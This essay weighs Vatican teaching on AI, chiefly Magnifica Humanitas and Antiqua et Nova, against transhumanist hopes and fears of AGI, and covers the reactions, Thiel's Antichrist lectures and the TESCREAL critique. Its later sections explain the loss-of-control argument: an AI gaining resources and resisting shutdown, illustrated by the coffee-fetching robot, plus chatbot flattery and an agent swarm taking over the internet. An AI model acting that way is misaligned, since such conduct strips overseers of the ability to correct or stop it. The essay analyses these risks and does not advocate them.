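A developer who expects AI to cure Alzheimer's disease can tell the Vatican that patients will take the drug because it works, as they take penicillin, without worshipping anything. The Catholic response is to agree that accepting a cure isn't idolatry.

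But Catholics object to some of the means. Amodei expects better embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease and perhaps much mental illness. Companies already sell tests that estimate an embryo's risk of common diseases. Parents use the results to choose which embryo to implant, and clinics freeze or discard the rest. The Church regards every embryo as a human life that deserves protection, so in this case it can say that people literally treat weaker lives as expendable. Someone who thinks an embryo has little or no moral status will see only the benefit of a healthy child. This disagreement is much older than AI, and arguments about idolatry are unlikely to settle it.

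Transhumanists also reply that people have always extended their limits. Bostrom argues that a hunter-gatherer might already think us posthuman because of our cities, hospitals and telephones, yet we haven't lost our dignity. Amodei notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, and says that doubling it again would be "on trend".

The history supports Amodei less than it seems to. Most of the gain in life expectancy came from preventing early deaths, particularly of children, as he partly concedes. Psalm 90 gives the length of a life as seventy years, or eighty for the strong, and that is still about right. People are now far more likely to reach old age, but the limit of old age has moved much less. Amodei's other evidence, including drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, makes longer lives seem possible, but it doesn't make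 a lifespan of 150 a continuation of what doctors have already done.

The Catholic answer is that people can move a limit without despising it. Leo says that human beings are "called to self-transcendence", through love and without contempt for their limitations. Some Catholics think this doesn't go far enough. An essay in the National Catholic Reporter draws on Teilhard de Chardin to argue that Leo presupposes a fixed human essence that technology either serves or threatens, whereas Teilhard asked what humanity is becoming through technology. A defender of Leo could reply that the essence may stay fixed while the limits move, since someone who lived to 150 would still be human.

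Finally, a transhumanist may find it strange that the Church calls his hopes arrogant when it has itself promised eternal life for two thousand years. He can add that doctors will be able to test a treatment for ageing, whereas nobody comes back from heaven to confirm the Church's promise. Christians believe that Jesus did come back from the dead, but the transhumanist doesn't share that belief.

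The Catholic reply is that eternal life is different from an endless extension of earthly life, which Benedict said in *Spe Salvi* would become monotonous and eventually unbearable. Bostrom would presumably answer that a mind able to redesign itself need never be bored, though neither he nor Benedict can know what endless life would be like.

The promises of longer life and of heaven compete less than either side tends to suggest. A woman who lived to 150 in good health could hope for heaven throughout her life, and she would still die. Even people who never aged would die eventually, in accidents if nothing else. A treatment for ageing conflicts with Christian hope only if people expect it to do what they would otherwise ask of God. Kurzweil may expect that, but most people who want to avoid dementia don't.

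### Reactions to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, was one of the most anticipated speakers at the encyclical's presentation on 25 May 2026, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). By then, Church leaders and Silicon Valley executives had been meeting for nearly a decade in conversations called the Minerva Dialogues.

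Others were less friendly. Tech Brew reported that Blake Scholl, who runs a company developing a supersonic airliner, called the encyclical a "bad take". The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, partly agreed with Leo about the danger of AI dominating people, but warned that governments given sweeping power over AI in the name of safety could use it for censorship and surveillance. Sacks's objection concerns who should hold the power, not salvation. Leo shares that concern but looks more to regulation.

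The most hostile reply also helps Leo most, because it shows that the Vatican didn't invent the attitude it condemns. Metz (2026), in *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*, reported for the New York Times from AGI House, a San Francisco home for people eager for AGI. The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick, in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, quotes a founder of the house as telling the paper that AI "displaces God" and is at least "something analogous to the Second Coming". Kaebnick doesn't name him, though a photograph with Metz's article shows a co-founder, Jeremy Nixon. Many developers would wince at the remark.

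Kaebnick answers with a question from Plato, whether good things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Believers can avoid the choice by saying that God and goodness are inseparable. That reply doesn't work for AI, because we can easily imagine an AI choosing something bad. So even someone who regards AI as a god has reason to regulate it.

The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, written the week after the encyclical came out. He describes the whole AI industry as "suffused with a religious fervor", with companies acting as both priest and prophet. That is too broad, since Amodei criticised this way of talking in 2024.

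Some of the criticism comes from people who share many of Leo's values. In its *Open Request for Dialogue with Pope Leo XIV on Posthumanism*, the Global Posthuman Network, a community of scholars, objects to paragraph 172, where Leo writes that some posthumanist currents envision "second-class" human beings who serve the interests of elites. The scholars reply that posthumanists have argued the opposite for decades and that Leo has confused them with transhumanists. They ask him for an audience and say their supporters include authors cited in the theological commission's study. Leo wrote only of "some" currents, but the passage quoted in the request doesn't identify any, so the scholars have good reason to ask which ones he meant.

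Christian transhumanists were mostly pleased. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, published in a Christian transhumanist newsletter in 2026, welcomes Leo's warning about the vulnerable and his point that Christians have long hoped to become more than they are. But it calls his Christian humanism a "Renaissance era philosophy" that may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age, without explaining which tools are missing. One reader commented that the movement should talk of becoming "more fully human", a phrase Leo could probably accept, instead of "more than human", which sounds as if God hadn't done enough by creating humans.

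John-Clark Levin, a research lead at Kurzweil Technologies, responded more favourably. In *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, he says the text is clearly not anti-AI and that Leo recognises the technology's potential for good as well as harm. He was surprised that Leo never explicitly mentions AGI. He had told The Verge that he wanted the Vatican to accept AGI as possible, and plausibly coming soon. Hayden Field (2026), in *The Pope isn’t AGI-pilled*, thinks there are good reasons for leaving AGI out. Levin regards the encyclical as the start of a conversation, because he expects future systems to raise even more urgent moral questions than those Leo discusses.

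## What papal documents say about catastrophic AI danger

Four months after the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* came out, a reporter asked Leo XIV about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and he answered that people should take the experts' worries seriously. The encyclical itself never mentions AGI, which surprised John-Clark Levin. The Vatican's written texts are harder to interpret than the pope's answer, because some passages concern the destruction of humanity, mostly in war, while others direct attention to more immediate problems.

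### Extinction as a question about war

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note from two Vatican departments, addresses the danger most plainly under the heading "AI and Warfare". In paragraph 99 it grants that AI could help nations seek peace, but quotes Francis's warning that remote-controlled weapons have dulled people's sense of the devastation they cause. It adds that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, although Catholic teaching permits war only as a last resort in self-defence, and that they could set off an arms race. In paragraph 100 it repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of weapons that find and strike targets by themselves, because they cannot make moral judgements.

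*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 101 that it is "a small step" from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It mentions AI researchers who speak of an "existential risk" and says that this danger "demands serious attention".

The departments don't explain why the step is small, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that it is. Drones that pick their own targets don't need a soldier to fire each one, as rifles do, so a government or militia that can afford ten thousand of them can send them all at once. Human extinction is a much larger step, because people would survive wherever the drones didn't reach. It would also require someone to want everybody dead or the owners to lose control of the machines. The departments' reasoning therefore supports their fear for "entire regions" better than their fear for "humanity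 itself".

The note's wording leaves room for a loss of control. It says the technology has "the potential to act" in ways that could threaten humanity's survival, whereas with most weapons the danger lies in what people do with them. An early footnote warns that the note's descriptions of AI's processes are figurative, but a machine could do the same harm either way. However, the note never describes how a system might escape its owners or what anyone should do if it did.

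Instead they cite older teaching about weapons. They quote a line about war's "uncontrollable destructive power" from Francis's 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti*, and the Second Vatican Council's call in 1965 for "an entirely new attitude" towards war. The council was responding to modern weapons of mass destruction, above all nuclear ones.

These quotations make fear of an AI catastrophe respectable in Catholic thought. Popes have warned since the 1950s that people could destroy civilisation with their own inventions, and in 2017 Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons. Nobody in the Vatican has called it idolatry to fear those weapons. But they are an imperfect precedent, because they can't make plans, as an AI system might. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and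 nuclear war, without limiting the warning to weapons.

### Why the departments worry more about people

In paragraph 102, the departments write that "the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention", but that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is what people with malicious intentions might do with AI. This passage is the best evidence that the Vatican plays down the danger from AGI.

How much the document plays down catastrophic danger depends on how we read "theoretical" and "immediate." "Theoretical" might mean that the disaster hasn't happened yet, which is true of any scenario of human extinction, or that the whole idea is speculation. "Immediate" describes when a danger arrives, not how bad it would be. Someone could agree that fraud and terrorism come first and still think that losing control of a superintelligence would be far worse. "Pressing" is stronger evidence that the document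 plays the danger down, because it seems to rank what deserves our effort.

The categories of theoretical risk and misuse also overlap. If an AI helped a terrorist design a pathogen that killed most of humanity, that misuse would cause an existential catastrophe. The departments blame "individuals" but then cite the atrocities of history as a warning, which is odd because governments and armies committed most of the largest ones.

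The departments put people first because AI, like any tool, "is an extension of human power". This probably seems obvious to them because they regard machine intelligence as only functional. If AI only ever extends human power, every AI disaster comes down to something people did. That may be true, but the people responsible need not be malicious or able to stop what they have started. A farmer who burns the stubble in his field is extending his own power over it, but the fire can still spread and burn down the village.

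In paragraph 103 of the note, the departments quote John Paul II, who said that humanity can turn the world into a garden "or reduce it to a pile of rubble". They warn of humanity "spiraling into self-destruction" and ask for "a clear stand" against all applications of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity". They take talk of human extinction seriously but, as the term "self-destruction" implies, they expect that humans would be the cause.

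The principle could apply to superintelligence because of the word "inherently." Some researchers believe that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that wouldn't kill people. If they are right, building one would seem to be the kind of thing the departments want everyone to oppose. But the departments were probably thinking of autonomous weapons, since they single out military uses of AI in the next sentence. A Catholic who wanted the Church to oppose superintelligence could cite this principle, but she would have to argue separately that nobody knows how to build one without killing people.

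In their conclusion, the departments give practical advice that suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes. They accept in paragraph 110 that people can't always predict the effects of AI at the start, and they ask everyone from families to international organisations to respond as those effects "become clearer". This is sensible for software that screens job applicants, because an employer can replace unfair software and compensate the people it rejected, but nobody could correct an extinction afterwards. Anyone who takes paragraph 101 seriously needs a way to act before the evidence is complete, and the departments don't offer one.

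### AGI under a different heading

*Antiqua et Nova* doesn't mention AGI in its section on warfare. The term appears in paragraph 104, immediately after the warning about self-destruction but under the heading about God, and the paragraph mentions people's optimism about AGI, not their fear of it.

The departments therefore don't use the term AGI when they write about machines that might destroy humanity, and they don't say in their passage on AGI that it might destroy anyone. They connect AGI with fear only in paragraph 9, near the start of the note.

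The departments organised the long middle part of their note by areas of life, such as work, health care, education and war. They had no heading for accidents or for machines that escape control, so war was the natural place for anything about mass death. This arrangement shows that in January 2025 they didn't think of AGI mainly as a physical danger, but not that they had considered the danger and rejected it.

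### What Leo puts in *Magnifica Humanitas*

In paragraph 14 of the encyclical, Leo rejects both naive enthusiasm and unfounded fear. His wording allows for well-founded fear and for enthusiasm that isn't naive. People who dread AGI will naturally consider their own fear well founded, and their opponents will quote the same paragraph against them. Paragraph 14 alone can't settle who is right, because that depends on the evidence for the danger.

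Paragraph 98 is more helpful to those who are afraid. In it, Leo describes AI systems as "cultivated" and says that their inner workings are unknown. This accurately describes how companies make them. Engineers choose a design and gather an enormous amount of text and other data, and then an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers improve. Nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows. Researchers can decode some of what goes on inside, but developers still discover much of what a system can do by testing it after training.

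Building AI without understanding how it works might do harm, because engineers who don't know why a system behaved well in their tests can't be sure it will keep behaving well once it has more power or faces a new situation. Many of the researchers who fear AGI start from this point. Leo's description also fits poorly with the departments' remark that AI is like any other tool, since engineers have to experiment on an AI system to find out what it will do, which isn't true of a tool like a hammer.

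Leo doesn't go on to make any claim about AGI. He may think AGI is a fantasy, or he may have left it out because experts disagree about what the term means and an encyclical has to make sense for decades. Everything he writes about systems that nobody understands would also apply to an AGI.

In paragraphs 197 to 200, Leo insists on human control over weapons. An incident from 1983 shows why this can matter. That September, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it strange that the Americans would start a war with only five, and he correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. An automatic system might have passed the alarm on, or even retaliated.

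Petrov could overrule the computer because he had time to think and knew enough to doubt it. An officer who gets ten seconds to approve a list of targets from a system whose reasoning no one can explain has only nominal control. Leo's point about unknown inner workings in paragraph 98 therefore makes the demand for human control harder to meet than it sounds.

Keeping people in charge of weapons would make some catastrophes less likely, including an accidental nuclear war. It would do much less to prevent harm from an AI that acted through ordinary computers or persuaded people to help it. To guard against that, governments would have to control systems that no one had classified as weapons.

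### Whether Leo has asked for a pause

Leo also says in paragraph 106 that slowing AI down can be a form of responsible care. He is responding to a suspicion that anyone who wants to do so must be against progress.

News reports describe this more strongly. In *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*, an Associated Press report, Winfield writes that Leo called in his encyclical for robust regulation and a slowdown of the technology. In *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, published in the Jesuit magazine America on 16 September, Wysocki (2026) goes further, writing that Leo talked about an "A.I. pause" well before that month's uproar over the idea.

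A company that slows down might test each model for three months longer before selling it, while a company that pauses stops training stronger models until some condition is met. In paragraph 106, Leo gives moral support to both by saying that slowness *can* be responsible, but this permits slowness without obliging anyone to stop. "Slowdown" is a fair summary of the direction he favours, but "pause" is a stretch if it suggests that he has asked laboratories to halt their work.

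Still, the timing made Leo's words more important. By late September, Winfield reports, several large AI companies, including Anthropic, had called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. In May, readers could have taken Leo's preference for a slower pace as an outsider's caution about modern life, but four months later people who build the technology were asking for much the same thing.

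Competition is the obvious obstacle to a slowdown. A company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival, and President Trump has often said the United States must stay ahead of China. A slowdown therefore needs an agreement, which may be one reason Leo keeps asking for international rules.

### What he has said since May

When Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026, he called AI an "epochal turning point", according to the Diocese of Hamilton's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical Letter, Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He also warned against uses of technology that foster exclusion and domination. These are harms that people do to one another with AI's help, similar to the misuse that worried the departments in 2025.

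He returned to the subject at a Vatican meeting on 24 September, the day before he left for France, where he was due to raise it again in Paris. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) has a more alarming headline than its contents justify, since few people would call the serious problems in its summary an apocalypse. These are autonomous warfare and unrestrained automation, which the newspaper describes as threats to human dignity and global stability.

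Leo was much more direct on 28 September, when he spoke to reporters on the flight home. According to Winfield, a reporter asked what countries, especially the United States and China, should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. But Mares (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*, says the reporter asked whether Leo worried that AI could pose such risks or even wipe out humanity. The reporter may well have asked both. If Mares is right about the wording, the concerns Leo went on to defend included extinction.

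Leo said that he was not "in panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take seriously "the concerns raised by many of the experts". Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", and Leo said he didn't think they were "fake news". He also seems to have rejected the idea that people invent the danger for financial or other gain, though his wording was unclear. "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he said, adding that closing our eyes to it was "probably not the most responsible way to go about that".

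He wanted politicians, the heads of AI companies and social organisations to meet and discuss present developments and "what could be down the road". He also mentioned a news report from that afternoon about guardrails that the chip company Nvidia was introducing, and said Nvidia had previously resisted outside regulation.

Editors chose very different parts of the pope's answer for their headlines. The Associated Press led with his contradiction of Trump, while Mares's article led with his not losing sleep. *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* (Dulle, 2026) and The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) each report both parts of the answer. The two are compatible, because a person can sleep well and still think that a danger is real, as most people who lived through the Cold War presumably did. A Christian who trusts God with the future has another reason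 to stay calm.

An answer to a reporter on an aeroplane has very little teaching authority, but it may be better evidence of what Leo himself thinks than a formal text. Nobody had drafted it for him, and he was answering a question about catastrophe that the encyclical puts less bluntly. He didn't endorse any particular forecast, such as Amodei's, or use the term AGI in the remarks Winfield quotes.

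### Two readings of the texts

Some readers conclude that the Vatican regards the danger from AGI as speculation. Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, comes close to this view in a 2025 essay on *Antiqua et Nova* for the magazine Commonweal. He writes that *Antiqua et Nova* distinguishes sharply between human and machine intelligence "to temper both hopes and fears" about human-level AGI in the foreseeable future. He thinks the document casts convincing doubt on the prospects for truly human-level AGI, and that AI systems are "tools, not independent agents".

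Banchoff criticises the departments for not dealing fully with machines that imitate caring people ever more closely, and he wants governments to regulate AI's social effects. His concern is false intimacy, and he doesn't discuss the researchers in paragraph 101 who fear for humanity's survival.

His interpretation fits the words "hypothetical" and "theoretical" in *Antiqua et Nova*, the priority the departments give to misuse, and Leo's later warning about unfounded fear. It is harder to reconcile with paragraph 101 itself, since people who thought the danger was mere speculation would hardly write that it "demands serious attention", or warn two paragraphs later about humanity's self-destruction. A defender could answer that these passages are about weapons, not AGI. That answer works fairly well for the 2025 note, but it doesn't work for paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo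 says that the inner workings of AI systems in general are unknown, and it fails completely for what he said on the plane.

Other readers think the Vatican objects only to utopian hopes and shares the fear of catastrophe. Journalists tend to give this impression. Winfield contrasts Leo with a president who dismisses the danger, and Wysocki presents him as an early advocate of a pause. Both are writing about Leo, though, and the departments published their note while Francis was still pope.

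Paragraph 102 is the biggest problem for this view. There the departments call the researchers' fear theoretical and turn at once to something more pressing, which they would have had no reason to do if they fully shared it. The encyclical is also a problem, because paragraph 14 implies that Leo thinks at least some fears of AI are unfounded, and because such a long text about AI never mentions AGI. The departments also object to more than hopes, since they criticise weapons and the malicious use of AI at length without suggesting that the people responsible are utopians.

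Both interpretations also overlook how the Vatican's view changed. Its writers consistently feared that people would use AI to dominate and kill one another, but they were slower to consider that a machine might do the harm without anyone intending it. *Antiqua et Nova* devotes half a sentence to that possibility. The departments wrote the document in January 2025, when many experts still thought of AI agents as unreliable assistants. By September 2026, after the companies themselves had begun asking for more time, Leo was telling reporters that it would be irresponsible to dismiss what the experts feared.

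## Whether fear of AGI falls under the same critique

If hope in AGI can be a false religion, fear of it might be one too. Leo XIV thinks people should take the experts' worries seriously, but a sceptic could reply that their predictions of catastrophe come from the Book of Revelation, as do the enthusiasts' predictions of paradise. Several writers have argued along these lines. The investor Peter Thiel has gone further and linked people who want to slow AI down with the Antichrist.

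### Judgement day without God

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology at Knox College in Illinois, noticed in the early 2000s that some writers on AI sounded like early Christians. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) finds three features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular science books about robots and AI. The writers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to live there in purified bodies. For a mind copied onto a computer, the computer is in effect the purified body. In the ancient texts God brings about the new world, but Geraci says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* that modern believers "slide out God" and substitute supposed cosmic laws of science. His *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* attributes the spread of these beliefs to apocalyptic ideas that already pervaded Western culture.

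Almost all of this is about hope. Geraci's leading examples, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, looked forward to a paradise, so his work supports the Vatican's view of transhumanism but shows little about the fear of AI. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, extends the pattern to "doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Their story also has a time of tribulation, a threat to everyone's existence, an intervention that averts it and a utopia afterwards. Thelot calls the superintelligence in this story "a quasi-magical entity" and mentions a list of predicted dates for the end of the world, of which every one that has passed was wrong.

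The likeness goes beyond the plot. A small group learns of the danger before everyone else, tries to convert the rest, and rearranges careers and savings around the coming event. Epstein includes "threats of damnation" among the religious features of belief in AI. A notorious example dates from 2010, when a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum started by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post. The imagined punishment recalls hell, though few people on the forum seem to have believed in it.

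### One family of beliefs

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the utopians and the doomers belong to one movement. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, introduced on the web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace much of the drive to build AGI to the eugenics movement. Torres thinks the two camps want more or less the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill us before we reach it.

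There is good evidence that fear of AGI is related to hope for it. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, and only later decided that one would probably kill everyone. Nick Bostrom wrote both the fable against ageing and one of the best-known books on the danger of superintelligence. Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, can reach either hope or fear by the same reasoning. Writing in Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman explains that for the philosopher William MacAskill, even a small chance that AI will destroy countless future people makes preventing it as urgent as fighting climate change. Someone who thinks AGI could benefit those people has an equally strong reason to build it.

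The label "TESCREAL" covers people who want opposite things. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen, who champions faster AI development, for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop that development. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is of very little use for predicting what someone wants governments to do about AI.

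Gebru and Torres's recommendation is also close to what many doomers want. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they want researchers to build systems with a well-defined scope instead of AGI. Someone who expected AGI to kill everyone would welcome it if the whole industry took this advice.

### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, once gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and recordings leaked. According to a news agency report on SpaceDaily, he said the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Reason (2025) quotes a later lecture in which he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because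 they "argue for world government to stop science". The Vatican's theologians had cited Bostrom as an authority on transhumanism, so different critics have accused him of hoping for too much from technology and of trying to stop it.

Thiel builds on a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". He argues that a tyrant who wanted to rule the world would need a reason that frightened people would accept, and that the danger of extinction would serve very well. Treaties and agencies set up to control AI would then give the tyrant the means to rule. Thiel thinks some of these means already exist. In his opening lecture, he complained that tax treaties and financial surveillance have made it "quite difficult to hide one's money".

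Bostrom argued in 2019 that if a future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation, preventing disaster might require extensive surveillance and strong global governance. A permanent world authority over computing could become a tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Benedict XVI's objection to guaranteed goodness also applies to an authority that promises to keep everyone safe for ever.

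But this is an objection to a remedy. It gives no reason to think AI is safe, and Thiel himself doesn't seem to think it is. In First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026), he and Sam Wolfe write that young people "understand and fear the existential dangers" of AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and falling populations. Most of the essay is about Benedict, who they think secretly believed he was living in the last days, and it doesn't discuss AI regulation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel has since extended his argument to Leo, claiming that Leo's support for regulation makes him an unwitting helper of the Antichrist. Leo has in fact asked for a slower pace.

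When Thiel took his Antichrist lectures to Rome in March 2026, Catholic universities with early links to the event denied official involvement, according to the Associated Press' *Thiel brings Antichrist lectures to Vatican’s doorstep, and Catholic institutions back away*. In *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, Bove (2026) quotes a complaint in the Italian bishops' newspaper that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress".

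Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who has advised Francis and Leo on AI, argues that Thiel warns against a false saviour while offering one himself. Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?* summarises his essay. In it, Benanti says that institutions which buy Palantir's software also adopt Thiel's view that ordinary people can't govern themselves and that only "a technocratic order imposed by an elite of sovereigns" can prevent the apocalypse. Benanti also takes Thiel to believe that salvation can come only from a despotic world government. That is difficult to reconcile with lectures in which Thiel treats world government as the Antichrist's method. Benanti is more convincing about what Palantir's products do than about what Thiel secretly wants.

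The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro (2026) is more generous. In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, he grants that technology could become an instrument of total control and that a peace can hide injustice. Thiel thinks an "unjust peace", which people accept in return for security, is more likely than a world war or a just peace. Spadaro calls the point real, but observes that Thiel's answer is to speed up and deregulate the technologies that would make such control possible, some of which Thiel invests in or helps to build. Thiel's distrust of international institutions also makes it harder to address the global risks he admits exist.

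Thiel's lectures also feature the *katechon*, a Greek word from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians for whatever holds back the final evil. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver replies to the idea that Christians need a political power to hold it back. He appeals to René Girard, the French thinker who taught Thiel at Stanford. Girard saw great danger in a new union of church and state, and thought that sincere Christian practice restrains evil well enough. Christian practice may restrain evil in general, but it is hard to see how it would restrain a badly made machine.

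### Whether a pope could say the same

None of the papal and Vatican texts discussed so far describes fear of AGI as a religion or idolatry. Leo comes closest when he rejects "unfounded" fear, but his objection is that such fear lacks evidence.

The Second Book of Kings tells the Israelites not to *fear* other gods or bow down to them, so dread can be a form of false worship. Someone who fears AGI, convinced that it holds the fate of the universe and that nothing else matters, might well be giving it a place that belongs to God.

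However, the prophet Jeremiah tells people not to fear idols because idols can do neither harm nor good. He compares them to scarecrows in a cucumber field and says they have to be carried because they can't walk. His reasoning doesn't apply to every man-made object, since an armed drone can do harm. People disagree about whether it applies to advanced AI.

### The argument for danger

Many people who fear AGI give an argument that mentions neither God nor the end of history. In a short form it has four steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

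1. AI systems can become better than humans at planning across many different fields.
2. Developers cannot reliably set the goals that such a system pursues.
3. Most goals give a capable system a reason to gain resources and to resist correction.
4. So there is a serious possibility that people will lose control of it.

People who accept the argument that the risk is serious disagree widely about the odds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked through a longer version of the argument in 2021 and put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods. The short version also leaves out some steps, including that someone must give the system enough access to do harm and that every attempt to contain it must fail.

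Believing that a machine can plan better than people isn't worship, just as a chess player doesn't worship the program that beats him. The machine wouldn't need to be conscious to plan better, either. In Commonweal, Thomas Banchoff calls the belief that computers might become conscious "an article of faith". He may be right, but his objection applies mainly to people who hope to live on inside a computer.

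The criticism of the technocratic paradigm has more force here, especially Leo's complaint that people make intelligence absolute. Some doomers write as though a sufficiently clever system could do almost anything at once, such as invent a new weapon by thought alone. Dario Amodei's reasons for doubting instant cures are also reasons to doubt instant doom, since a hostile system would have to wait for cells to grow too. Such delays make a sudden takeover less likely, but they are less reassuring if the system is patient or can get what it wants by persuading people and breaking into computers.

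The idolatry charge doesn't apply to the claim that developers can't reliably set a system's goals, because that claim is a strong reason to distrust AI, and an idolater trusts his idol. The claim also contradicts the confidence in human mastery that Francis criticised, and it fits Leo's remark that the inner workings of AI systems are unknown. A mild example is the unintended flattery that Anthropic found in its own chatbot. The worry is that the same sort of error would be harder to notice and correct in a much more capable system.

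The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for nearly any purpose. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody programmed it to survive. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of Omohundro's claim in 2021 for a simplified mathematical setting. For most goals, the best strategy tends to keep many options open, which usually means staying switched on. Real AI systems don't follow perfect strategies, and a system with modest goals might have little use for more power, so the proof doesn't show what any actual system will do.

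The critique of the technocratic paradigm is most damaging when applied to fear of AGI. The superintelligence in doomers' stories treats the whole world as raw material, recognises no limits and never considers whether it has enough. Francis describes modern industrial society in almost the same terms. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar point in 2017, suggesting that Silicon Valley's executives imagine a ruthless superintelligence because it resembles their own companies. Perhaps people expect an intelligent machine to seize everything only because the institutions around them try to do the same.

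The suggestion should make people less sure that *every* intelligent system would behave this way, but it is a poor reason for calm. If those same companies train AI systems to get results, and reward them more for finishing tasks than for stopping when they should, the systems may well pick up the habits that Francis describes. The developers' way of thinking would then help cause the danger.

The religious criticism of the loss-of-control argument applies mostly to what people do with its conclusion. Some decide that a dangerous superintelligence is inevitable, so a careful company must build a good one first to protect everybody. This is a salvation narrative with a machine as the saviour, and the Vatican's objections apply to it in full. Others fall into despair, which Catholics also regard as a sin. But someone can accept all four steps of the argument and simply want companies to stop,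 without hoping that machines will bring paradise.

### Explaining a belief without refuting it

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for the mistake of explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that it is false. His 1940s essay of that title invents Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that *because you are a man*." Bulver realised that he never needed to refute anybody. He could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain how he came to be so silly.

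Lewis's remedy was to check the claim first. If a man says he has a large balance at the bank and you suspect wishful thinking, you can find out only by going through the figures. If they are wrong, his psychology may help explain the mistake, but otherwise it doesn't matter. Lewis was defending Christianity, which critics had explained away as a comfort for the poor or a tool of the rich, so Christians have particular reason not to explain away other people's beliefs in the same way.

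A theory can resemble a religious story and still be right. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it looked suspiciously like Genesis. In the 1960s radio astronomers detected faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and most of the remaining doubters accepted it.

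Geraci, Thelot, Gebru and Torres could therefore be completely right about where the fear of AGI comes from, and developers might still be unable to set an AI's goals. Geraci, a historian of religious ideas, can trace a belief to its source without implying that it is false. Their work can show that someone is more certain than her reasons justify, but only if those reasons are examined.

The best answer to Lewis is that most people can't check the figures. Someone who can't read accounts has to trust an accountant, so it matters a good deal who pays him. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. If a group would have believed something whether or not it was true, their belief is no evidence for it. Many AI safety researchers entered the field because they were already worried. They read the same forums, and some depend on the same few donors. AI companies may also gain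 from describing their products as almost unimaginably powerful. When direct evidence is thin, an outsider should give the agreement of such people less weight than their numbers would otherwise warrant.

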